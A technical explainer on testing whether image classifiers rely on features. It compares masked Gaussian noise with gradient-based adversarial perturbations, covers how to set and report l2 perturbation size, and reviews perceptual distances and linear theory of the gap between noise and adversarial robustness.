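# Testing whether an image classifier relies on a feature: random noise, gradient-based perturbations and the meaning of l2 size

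## What the two tests are and what they try to measure

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a male duck on a pond "drake". The label alone does not show which features of the photograph produced it. It may have been the bird's head and plumage, or it may have been the water, because ducks and water often appear in the same photographs. A program that returns "drake" whenever a picture contains a certain kind of rippled surface will be right fairly often, but it will do badly on photographs of ducks away from water.

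Measuring accuracy on more photographs of the same kind does little to show whether a classifier relies on the bird or the water, since both strategies can score well. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two networks that both do well on a task about glasses yet rely on different features. Researchers therefore disturb the water while leaving the bird alone, record how the classifier's answers change, then do the reverse. The disturbance may be random noise or a pattern computed from the classifier's gradients to disrupt its answers as much as possible. When Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, added random noise to photographs of drakes, noise on the water reduced one classifier's accuracy more than noise on the bird did. Whether this means the classifier was recognising ponds depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss.

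### The classifier and the picture

The program receives the duck photograph as an array of numbers, x. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The classifier uses x to compute a score, called a logit, for each class on its list. Its answer is the class with the highest logit.

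The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If "drake" scores 9.1 and the runner-up, "goose", scores 6.4, the margin is 2.7. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The points where two classes tie for the highest logit form the decision boundary, and a perturbation causes an error by moving a correctly classified image across it.

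The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. It is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises if that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient exactly requires access to the classifier's weights, which are the numbers set during training, but the random noise test only requires feeding in pictures and reading off labels.

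Here, a feature is any property of the image that can carry information about the class. It can be a region such as the water, an object part such as the bill, or something spread over the image such as texture, shape or colour. For a region or a part, the experimenter needs a mask, which in its binary form is an array m of the same dimensions as the image, with 1 where a pixel belongs to the feature and 0 elsewhere. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) obtained binary masks by paying crowd workers to outline the object. Singla and Feizi instead used soft masks, with values from 0 to 1. They took these from a neural network's activation maps, which show where in the image a given unit responds, and they acknowledge that such a map may not cover the whole feature.

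A mask cannot isolate texture or shape, because both occupy the same pixels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead transforms the image to suppress one kind of information while disturbing the others as little as possible. For example, shuffling patches of the image destroys a duck's outline but preserves much of the texture of its plumage.

Finally, the experimenter needs a way to state how big a change is. Let δ be the array of changes, the disturbed image minus the original. Its l2 norm, or l2 size, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

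‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A perturbation's l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, ignoring sign. It can be much smaller than the l2 norm. If one pixel value changes by 0.5, both norms equal 0.5. If 10,000 pixel values each change by 0.005, the l2 norm is still 0.5, but the l-infinity norm is only 0.005, slightly more than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

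### Both tests in one notation

The noise test feeds the classifier

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where z is an array of independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the symbol ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the noise vanishes and the picture stays as it was. Where the mask is 1 each pixel value moves by a random amount with standard deviation σ (sigma). A soft mask gives something in between. The formula comes from Singla and Feizi. Moayeri and colleagues use the same one with binary masks and then clip the result, so that no pixel value falls below 0 or rises above 1.

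The gradient test feeds the classifier

x + d ⊙ m, with d chosen to maximise the loss subject to ‖d ⊙ m‖₂ ≤ ε

An optimisation procedure finds the pattern d by following the gradient, separately for each photograph, rather than drawing it at random. ε (epsilon) caps the l2 size of the change that actually reaches the picture. Lecture notes from MIT present this as ordinary training with the roles of the image and the weights exchanged, so the attack adjusts the image while the weights stay fixed. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, write the masked version much as above, with one 0-or-1 mask for the foreground, another for the background, and a separate size limit for each.

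*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the reverse form of this problem, which is to find the smallest change that alters the label under a chosen distance measure. Under the l2 norm, the size of that change is the distance from the photograph to the nearest point across the decision boundary. Fixing ε tests only whether the boundary lies within distance ε. A mask restricts both forms to changes that leave the rest of the picture untouched.

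σ and ε are on different scales. σ is the spread of the change at a single pixel value, while ε limits the l2 size of the whole change. A noise test at σ = 0.25 and a gradient test at ε = 0.25 therefore make changes of very different sizes on any reasonably large feature.

### Sensitivity, reliance and vulnerability

"Does the classifier use the water?" can mean at least three things.

Asking whether a classifier uses the water in a photograph can mean asking about any of three properties. Sensitivity is whether the output changes when someone disturbs the water. Reliance is whether the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on information that the water carries, and this is normally what people want to know. Worst-case vulnerability is whether some change to the water, however contrived, forces a wrong answer. A classifier can have a high degree of any one of these properties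 and little of the others.

A classifier can be sensitive to a feature without relying on it. Suppose every photograph in a dataset, whatever its class, has an identical grey strip along the bottom edge, and the classifier has large weights on the strip's pixels. The strip carries no information about the class, so accuracy on these photographs cannot depend on information from it. Swapping the strips of any two photographs would change nothing. But adding noise to the strip would change the logits substantially, quite possibly enough to cause errors.

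A classifier can also rely on a feature while being barely sensitive to noise in it. For example, a classifier might base its answer only on the average blue value of 10,000 water pixels. Independent noise with σ = 0.25 on each pixel is plainly visible in the picture, but it is as likely to raise a value as to lower it, so it mostly cancels out in the average. Ignoring clipping, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Someone using the noise test would correctly conclude that the classifier is robust to this noise, but wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on the water.

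These cases show a limit of the argument usually given for the noise test. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) states explicitly that if a model does not use the content of a region, noise there should have no effect, so if noise there lowers accuracy, the model uses the region. This holds as long as "use" means only that the region's pixel values enter the calculation. The model uses the grey strip in this sense, even though the strip does not help it classify ordinary images correctly. Nor does the absence of a drop in accuracy show that the model does not use a region.

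*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) formally defines a direct measure of reliance for prediction models in general. The method replaces the variable of interest in each case with its value from another case drawn at random, recomputes the expected loss, and divides it by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. For the duck, this would mean giving every photograph the water, or lack of it, from some other photograph. The definition depends on scrambling removing all the variable's information about the outcome while leaving the overall distribution of its values unchanged.

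Gaussian noise on pixels generally fails both conditions. At moderate σ the pond is still recognisable, which Singla and Feizi count as an advantage because they wanted to preserve the picture's content. Speckled water also probably didn't appear in the classifier's training data. The noise test therefore measures sensitivity to random disturbance of a stated size, and gives only indirect evidence about reliance. Moayeri and colleagues are fairly open about inferring one from the other. They treat accuracy under corruption as a proxy for sensitivity, then take a bigger drop from noise on the object than from noise on the background as a sign that the model uses the object more.

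The gradient test answers the vulnerability question most directly. If the search finds a pattern that changes the classifier's answer from "drake" to "goose", the classifier is vulnerable to that pattern. A failed search is weaker evidence that no such pattern exists, because the search may stop at a local optimum and miss one that would have worked. A successful search is only weak evidence of reliance, because it covers every pattern within the size limit, including patterns that never occur in real ponds. A classifier that identifies ducks well from the bird itself may still be fooled by one of these. Vulnerability also does not show that a feature was useless. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) concerns features that correlate with the correct class but that tiny optimised changes can switch to indicating another.

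Papers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is not about images, counts a predictor as relying on a spurious feature when that feature makes its output vary. That is closer to what "sensitivity" means here, although the variation comes from values that occur in deployment and not from added noise. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) defines a feature's sensitivity as the size of its input gradient and treats an excessive value as one of three signs that the feature is spurious. But the gradient measures how much a small change in the feature would affect the output, not what the feature contributes to accuracy or whether it belongs to the object. This distinction applies even to linear models, where the gradient is the coefficient. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) argues that the size of a coefficient and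 the model's reliance on a variable are different measures, since the coefficient ignores how the variables correlate with one another.

### Core and spurious features

If the classifier does rely on the water, calling that a fault takes a further judgement, which researchers usually express by sorting features into core and spurious. Singla and Feizi define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to occur with the object without being part of it. For the class "drake", the bill is core and the water is spurious. A spurious feature need not be in the background, and one of Singla and Feizi's examples is fingers for the class "band aid".

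Whether a feature is labelled core or spurious can depend on how the definition is worded. Singla and Feizi asked five crowd workers to judge each feature and took the majority answer. In an early version of the study, they described a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, which was reasonable because a dog without visible legs is still recognisable as a dog. When Singla and Feizi changed the wording to ask about parts of the object, limbs were labelled core.

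Whether a feature is core or spurious also depends on the class. Singla and colleagues show one visual feature, probably "mountain", that is core for the classes volcano and valley but spurious for marmot and ski. They also point out that a spurious feature can be good evidence. The glare of a flame may hide a matchstick completely, and the flame is then the best available reason to think that a matchstick is there. Other definitions differ. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Water in photographs of ducks would probably not qualify under that definition, because it helps predict the label.

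Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined what researchers mean by "spurious" in 287 papers. Only 12 used causation, the starting point of the statistical definition, as a criterion. The more common criteria were whether the correlation would hold on new data (126 papers) and whether it was relevant to the task (104). Less common were whether it could do harm and whether a human would use it. Some papers used several criteria. Bell and Wang conclude that calling a correlation spurious mostly reflects what the developer intended. In their example, a photograph labelled "tench" shows an angler holding up a fish. The angler counts as irrelevant largely because the list of labels includes the fish but not him.

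The distinction between core and spurious features is still useful. Most people would agree, for example, that water is a spurious feature for "drake". But no perturbation can reveal whether a feature is core or spurious, because the test only measures the effect of changing what is inside a mask. A person has to decide which label applies.

### The order of work

An experimenter with the duck photographs would first establish how large the perturbations of the water and the bird are, because comparing them means little otherwise. They would then choose the type of perturbation to suit the question, using noise to measure sensitivity to random disturbance or an optimised pattern to measure vulnerability. Finally, they would run the test on many photographs and also record the classifier's accuracy on the undisturbed versions.

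A drop in accuracy at that point may reflect general corruption, meaning that the perturbation damaged the picture in a way that would have lowered accuracy wherever it was applied. The experimenter therefore adds matched controls, applying the same perturbation, at equal size and over an equal area, to parts of the picture where the feature is absent. If speckling a patch of sky lowers accuracy as much as speckling an equal area of water, the drop is not evidence that the water in particular mattered. It is worth arguing about whether the classifier relied on the duck only after making this comparison.

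## How to set, convert and report the l2 size of a perturbation

To compare noise on the water with noise on a patch of sky, the experimenter has to give both perturbations the same l2 size. In a noise test they choose σ, and the l2 size is then about σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values the noise changes. Papers use different pixel scales and resolutions, sometimes without saying so, and the same l2 size can therefore describe very different amounts of distortion.

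### From sigma to l2 size

Suppose independent Gaussian noise changes k pixel values. Each change is σ times a standard normal draw, so the squared l2 size is σ² times the sum of k squared draws. A squared draw averages 1 and the sum averages k, which gives

‖δ‖₂ ≈ σ√k

The l2 size of the noise varies very little. Each squared standard normal draw has a variance of 2, so the sum of k of them has a standard deviation of √(2k), which is tiny compared with k when k is large. After taking the square root and scaling by σ, the l2 size has a standard deviation of roughly σ/√2, whatever the value of k. For a whole 224 by 224 colour image, √k is about 388, so noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 size of about 97, nearly always within 0.5 of that.

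Dividing an l2 size by √k gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, a kind of average in which large changes count for more. For Gaussian noise, this is σ. Moayeri and colleagues and Singla and Feizi both used networks adversarially trained at ε = 3. Over a whole image, where √k is about 388, that is 3/388, or about two brightness steps (2/255) per value. Noise at σ = 0.25 is therefore about 32 times larger than a perturbation at ε = 3, because σ measures the change per value and ε measures the l2 size of the whole perturbation.

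If a perturbation of the same l2 size, 3, is confined to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, it covers only 300 values. The average change per value is then 3/√300, or about 44/255, which is visible as an obvious blotch rather than a faint tint.

| Where the change goes | Pixel values (k) | √k | l2 size at σ = 0.25 | Average change at l2 size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 224 × 224 image | 150,528 | 388 | 97 | 2/255 |
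| Three quarters of it | 112,896 | 336 | 84 | 2.3/255 |
| One quarter of it | 37,632 | 194 | 49 | 3.9/255 |
| A 10 × 10 patch | 300 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 44/255 |
| Whole 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 55.4 | 13.9 | 14/255 |

### Regions of different area, and soft masks

If the duck fills a quarter of the photograph, noise at σ = 0.25 has an l2 size of 49 on the duck and 84 on everything else. (The two don't add up to 97 because the squares add, not the sizes.) Making both sizes 49 requires lowering σ on the background to about 0.14, which makes the noise fainter on each background pixel than on each duck pixel.

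An experimenter can match noise by σ, which keeps it equally dense, or by l2 size, which keeps the total equal. Both choices are valid, but they can't both be met when the areas differ, which is why experimenters match controls on area as well as l2 size. Moayeri and colleagues and Singla and Feizi each ran their noise tests both ways.

With a soft mask, the noise at pixel value i has standard deviation σmᵢ, so the l2 size is close to σ‖m‖₂, the noise level times the l2 norm of the mask. A mask that equals 0.5 everywhere has a norm of 194, the same as a binary mask over a quarter of the image. Faint noise across the whole picture can therefore have the same l2 size as strong noise on the duck alone. Software often stores a mask as one number per pixel, while the noise goes into three colour channels. Using the norm of the stored mask then understates the l2 size by a factor of √3.

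### Scale, normalisation and resolution

Converting pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 multiplies every l2 size by 255. The size of 97 becomes about 24,700, although the picture is the same. The scale is usually obvious from the magnitude, but not always. Singla and Feizi also generated images that exaggerate a feature, and they give the limit on the amount of change as 500 without stating the pixel range. If this is an l2 limit on the 0 to 1 scale, it has no effect, because turning a black 224 by 224 image white, the largest possible change, only has size 388. If it is on the 0 to 255 scale, it corresponds to about 2 on the 0 to 1 scale.

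Channel normalisation causes a similar problem. Many classifiers first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. The mean cancels in the difference between two images, but the division still rescales that difference. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train most of these classifiers, the usual standard deviations are all near 0.225, so a perturbation of size 3 in pixel values has size of about 13 after normalisation. The same ε therefore sets a different test depending on whether the code applies it to the pixels or to the normalised array.

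The l2 size of a perturbation also depends on the image's resolution. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating every pixel leaves it looking the same but doubles the l2 size of any perturbation in it. The effect of shrinking depends on the perturbation. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves the l2 size of a smooth change, but it reduces that of independent noise to about a quarter, because the noise partly cancels within each block. If the classifier's software resizes images, the relevant l2 size is the one at the resolution the network receives.

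### Clipping

The formula σ√k applies when every pixel value can move freely in both directions. A black pixel can't get darker, so clipping removes the downward half of the noise and halves the mean square. At σ = 0.25, the l2 size of the noise on an entirely black or white region is 29% below the formula, compared with only about 4% for a mid-grey region. Noise on dark water or pale sky can therefore differ in size from noise on a brown duck, even when σ and area are the same.

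Clipping also changes the average brightness. On black pixels at σ = 0.25, it removes all the downward changes, so the region becomes about 0.1 brighter on average. In the example of a classifier that averages the blue values over the water, the noise almost entirely cancelled out, but it would not if the water were very dark.

At high noise levels the pattern reverses, and clipping reduces the noise more for mid-grey values than for black ones. This is because a mid-grey value can move by at most 0.5, while a black one can move by up to 1. Moayeri and colleagues used values of σ from 30/255 to 210/255. At the top of that range, more than half of mid-grey and black values are clipped. The average change after clipping works out at about 0.42 for mid-grey and 0.47 for black, against a nominal 0.82.

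The remedy is to measure the size after clipping, by subtracting the original image from the one the classifier receives and taking the norm of the difference. To reach a particular size, the experimenter can keep one random draw fixed and adjust σ until the measured size matches the target. This works because raising σ never makes a clipped change smaller, although clipping also sets a maximum size that no σ can exceed. Saving the images as 8-bit files also rounds every value, and over a 224 by 224 image this rounding has an l2 size of about 0.4. That is negligible compared with noise of size 97, but it matters for an optimised perturbation of size 0.5.

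A reader who wants to repeat or compare a test needs to know:

- the pixel range, and whether the size refers to values before or after normalisation
- the resolution, and the number of pixel values inside the mask (for a soft mask, the sum of its squared values)
- the σ or ε that the experimenter set
- the l2 size measured after clipping, averaged over the photographs, with its spread
- the average change per pixel value.

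The fourth item is worth reporting for a gradient test even though ε already limits the size, because the search may stop below that limit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) limits the l-infinity norm to 8/255 and reports the size its attack reached, which is at most exactly 8/255 in every condition. It also repeats the attack at 2, 4 and 16/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should report a whole curve, showing the share of images still classified correctly at every perturbation size. That seems right for feature tests too, since a single ε can be so small that perturbing either region has no effect, or so large that accuracy collapses for both.

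### What an l2 size leaves out

Reordering the entries of δ or flipping any of their signs doesn't change its l2 norm. The norm therefore doesn't measure where the changes are or how they line up with one another, both of which strongly affect how well people can see a change.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to increase a perturbation to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat step by step until they could just notice it. They analysed responses from 42 participants who passed every attention check. On the macaw, the median participant noticed a pattern from a gradient attack at an l2 size of about 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale. When the perturbation moved every pixel value by the same amount, dark values up and bright ones down, the median was about 4,402. On the 0 to 1 scale, these sizes are about 4 and 17.

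Position made a difference even when the number of changed values was fixed. Changing 288 red values around the cat's eyes became noticeable at a median of 37 brightness steps, but 288 red values scattered over the picture took 62. Colour also mattered. On the panda, people noticed changes to all three channels of 96 pixels at 31 steps, compared with 57.5 steps for the red channel of 288 pixels. The two perturbations in each pair have the same l2 size at the same number of steps, so no single l2 threshold can mark where both become noticeable. Sen and colleagues designed these patterns so that no values were clipped, so clipping can't explain the differences.

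Visibility also depends on spatial frequency, meaning how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark. According to *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025), people detect greyscale patterns most easily at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, and less easily when the pattern is coarser or finer. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, so moving closer to the screen changes how visible a pattern is, and no formula that uses only pixel values can determine whether a perturbation is visible. Changes also show up more on flat areas than on textured ones, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), so the same speckle could be obvious on calm water and hard to find in a duck's plumage.

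A perturbation of modest l2 size can change what the picture shows, in which case a changed answer from the classifier may not be a mistake. This is a more serious problem for a reliance test than whether the perturbation is visible. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this with 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel thumbnails in ten classes. They made two perturbed versions of each image, both at an l2 size of exactly 6 and both meant to fool a neural network. One version started from an image with high structural similarity to the original and the other from an image with low similarity, as measured by SSIM, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. People named the object correctly 93% of the time on the original images, 89% on the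 high-similarity versions and 57% on the low-similarity versions. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

A size of 6 is large for a thumbnail, at about 28/255 per pixel value. The same average change on a 224 by 224 image would have size 42. Sharif and colleagues' result shows that at one fixed size, the arrangement of the changes can decide whether people still recognise the object. It doesn't show that every l2 limit in use is too loose, since they accept that at a lower limit it might be impossible to fool people at all.

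Conversely, images that look much the same can be far apart in l2 distance. For example, Sharif and colleagues describe slightly rotated or shifted thumbnails of a dog and a horse that are at l2 distances of at least 15.83 from the originals, where the largest possible distance is 55.43.

Larger photographs give an even starker example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of l2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using 22. They then added random noise of the same sizes to the original photographs and described the result as imperceptible. That description may be slightly generous, since a size of 19 at 224 by 224 is about 12/255 per value, but nobody would mistake the noisy goldfinch for a pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues add that this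 will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small l2 change. For example, changing every value in a distant 20 by 20 pixel duck by 0.3 has an l2 size of 10, so a gradient test with an ε of 10 could paint over the duck, even though 10 is only about a tenth the size of σ = 0.25 noise over the whole image.

### Why researchers keep using it

Norms are popular partly out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms to measure attacks, half of them because other papers had. But there are also decent reasons to use norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls them imperfect models of human perception but defends them as mathematically explicit, with the norm and the limit both part of the definition of robustness. Anyone can compute an l2 size from two images without choosing a network or recruiting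 participants, and the result doesn't change when somebody releases a better model of vision.

The l2 norm can also be used to prove that small enough perturbations cannot change a classifier's answer. In a linear classifier, the margin is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of l2 size s can lower this margin by at most s times the l2 norm of the weights. If the margin is 2.7 and the weight norm is 0.9, no perturbation with l2 size below 3 can change the answer. Proofs for deep networks are more complicated but give the same kind of guarantee.

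A guarantee of this kind covers every image within the limit, including images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under l-infinity changes of up to 0.4. They edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits, and the network agreed with human labellers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was still correct, because it defined accuracy by the original labels.

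A more modest defence of the norm is that it provides a partial test. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) argues that people frequently can't see perturbations of small norm, and calls robustness to them "a reasonable lower bound" for robustness in terms of human perception. This is easier to understand as a lower bound on errors. A mistake caused by an invisible change within the l2 limit counts under any sensible measure of perception, but a classifier that makes no such mistakes may still fail on a small rotation, which the l2 limit excludes.

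The case for l2 is stronger in feature tests than in security, because feature tests use the size only to rule out the explanation that the water received a bigger change than the sky. The size doesn't have to track human vision for this purpose. It also doesn't fully track the classifier's response, because a network can be far more sensitive to some patterns than to others of the same size.

### Perceptual distances as replacements

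The usual alternative to l2 size is a measure designed to predict how similar people will judge two images to be. SSIM uses a fixed formula, while LPIPS and DISTS compare the two images' activations in a neural network, with weights fitted to human ratings. A higher SSIM, or a lower LPIPS or DISTS distance, means the images are more alike.

SSIM has some of the same faults as l2. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy, and 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* compared a range of measures with data on human contrast detection and found that only a few predicted it reliably. SSIM responded most strongly to fine patterns, where human sensitivity declines, and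 some of the network-based measures gave erratic results.

Experiments with people have given conflicting results on whether these measures are an improvement. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected human ratings of attacked images and concluded that image-fidelity measures are a good substitute for norms. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and distances between network activations also did not stay constant at the point where people just noticed a change. The measure that varied least was the l3 pixel norm, which uses cubes where l2 uses squares. The results may differ because rating how damaged an image looks is a different task from spotting the first sign of damage. The test of network activations was also rather harsh, because Sen and colleagues computed the distance inside the same network that their gradient attacks had targeted.

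Recent papers mostly report perceptual distances alongside a norm, not in place of it. The extra number is useful because the same norm limit can produce very different amounts of distortion in different images. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, the images at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 have a mean LPIPS of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07. *RAID* also notes that a low LPIPS does not show that people can't see the change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) caps how much an attack may change any one place and finds that LPIPS and DISTS both fall while the attack remains highly effective. It does not claim that people would find the result harder to detect.

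An LPIPS value means little to most readers without a comparison. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* provides useful ones. Its perturbations have a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Re-encoding the same images as high-quality JPEG files gives 0.006, and cropping them by two pixels and resizing gives 0.074. By this measure, the attack is about as disruptive as a trivial crop.

Researchers keep developing better distance measures. *JLD* (2026) tested a new one on 40 comparisons chosen because existing measures disagreed about them. Ten people judged which of two distorted images was closer to the original. *JLD* matched the majority on 24 of 28 comparisons and DISTS on 14 of 26. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and because the cases were deliberately hard, both figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust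 Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures distance inside an adversarially trained network and finds that some edited images are close to their originals in l2 but far from them by perceptual measures.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that all perceptual distances built on neural networks are themselves open to adversarial attack. Adversarial training also helps with this weakness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) adversarially trained CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and its agreement with human similarity judgements improved by 3 to 7%. The researchers still needed l2 to check that the resulting distance was hard to fool, because they attacked it with perturbations of l2 size 3.

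There may be no perfect replacement for l2 distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

Feature tests call for further caution because a network-based distance depends on another network's sensitivities. If the network inside LPIPS responds strongly to the texture of water, then matching noise on the water and the duck by LPIPS will make the noise on the water weaker, and the classifier under test will appear to depend on water less than it would at equal l2 size. It is safer to match the perturbations by l2 size after clipping and also report LPIPS, with a JPEG copy or a small crop for comparison. Sharif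 and colleagues also recommend studies with human participants. Even a small study asking people whether they still see a duck in the perturbed photographs would help a feature test.

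## Why noise and optimised perturbations of equal size have different effects

Random noise with an l2 size of 97 may leave a classifier's answer unchanged even when an optimised perturbation of size 0.5 changes it. This is because the optimised perturbation lies entirely in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, whereas noise is spread over 150,528 directions, most of which hardly affect the margin. For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact difference in effect, and experiments suggest that many deep networks behave similarly for inputs close to a photograph.

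### The linear case

Suppose the margin of "drake" over "goose" is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

M(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Adding a perturbation δ changes the margin by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever the photograph shows. The classifier makes an error when this change makes the margin negative.

With noise, each δᵢ is σzᵢ, so each term wᵢδᵢ has mean 0 and variance σ²wᵢ². The zᵢ are independent, so the variances add up to σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The change in the margin is therefore Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂.

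An optimised perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₂, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit used earlier for guarantees. The perturbation −εw/‖w‖₂ achieves this drop by changing each pixel value in proportion to its weight. An attacker can find it in one step because the gradient of a linear margin is w everywhere.

The distance from the photograph to the decision boundary is D = M(x)/‖w‖₂. An optimised perturbation reaches the boundary when ε equals D. Noise crosses it with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

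If D is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the boundary is two standard deviations away, and noise causes an error about 2.3% of the time. That noise has an l2 size of about 97, which is 194 times the size of the optimised perturbation that is certain to cause an error. If the experimenter shrinks the noise to an l2 size of 0.5, σ falls to about 0.0013 and the boundary is 388 standard deviations away, so the experimenter would never see an error.

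The figure of 388 is √n. Noise of l2 size s typically moves the image only about s/√n towards or away from the boundary, and the rest of the movement is parallel to it. The same happens on a smaller scale with the classifier that averages 10,000 blue values, where noise at σ = 0.25 mostly cancelled out. An optimised perturbation of the same l2 size, 25, would lower every value by 0.25 and so lower the average by 0.25, which is √10,000 = 100 times the typical effect of the noise.

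### The square-root gap

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a two-class linear classifier's robustness to random noise is larger than the distance to its boundary by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. They defined robustness to noise as the largest l2 size at which random perturbations change the answer no more than a chosen fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1%, the factor is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The Gaussian formula gives 0.43√d, because noise changes the answer 1% of the time when the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away.

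They also measured both quantities for support vector machines, after scaling every image to an l2 norm of 1. For a linear one that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08 and the robustness to noise was 0.97. The ratio is 12, which matches 0.43√d for a 28 by 28 image. For airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24, which also matches the formula. The second match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance is rounded to 0.04. Support vector machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries had similar ratios, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

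An artificial task in the same paper shows that a classifier can withstand moderate noise and still rely on a faint feature. Each image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixel values gets every image right from brightness alone and ignores the line's direction. For images with 2,500 pixels, its robustness to noise is at least 15 times its distance to the boundary, so moderate noise would rarely cause an error.

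### Perturbations that are partly random

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied semi-random noise, which is between pure noise and a full attack. They drew m random patterns and searched for the smallest combination of them that changes the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with d inputs and weight vector w, the size of this combination is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary, because the projection of w onto the span of m random patterns has about m/d of the squared length of w. This approximation is rough for a single random pattern and improves as m grows.

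Even limited optimisation therefore greatly reduces the perturbation size needed to cause an error. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10. For the photograph at distance 0.5, an attacker restricted to about 1,500 random patterns could expect to find an error at an l2 size of around 5, while random noise of size 97 fails to cause one almost 98% of the time.

For nonlinear classifiers, the result depends on how sharply the decision boundary bends. At each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the photograph's distance to the boundary, multiplied by a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. The semi-random size then stays between roughly 0.9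 and 1.45 times its value for a linear classifier. The condition applies to the boundary between one pair of classes at a time, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it. It also doesn't apply to classes with distant boundaries.

With m at 1% of d and a distance of 0.5, the radius must be at least 250. With one random direction (m = 1), it must be more than 375,000, although an all-black image and an all-white one are only 388 apart. The boundary would have to be practically flat across the whole space of images. The square-root rule may hold even when this sufficient condition isn't met, but the theorem is weaker support for the rule under pure noise than under semi-random noise.

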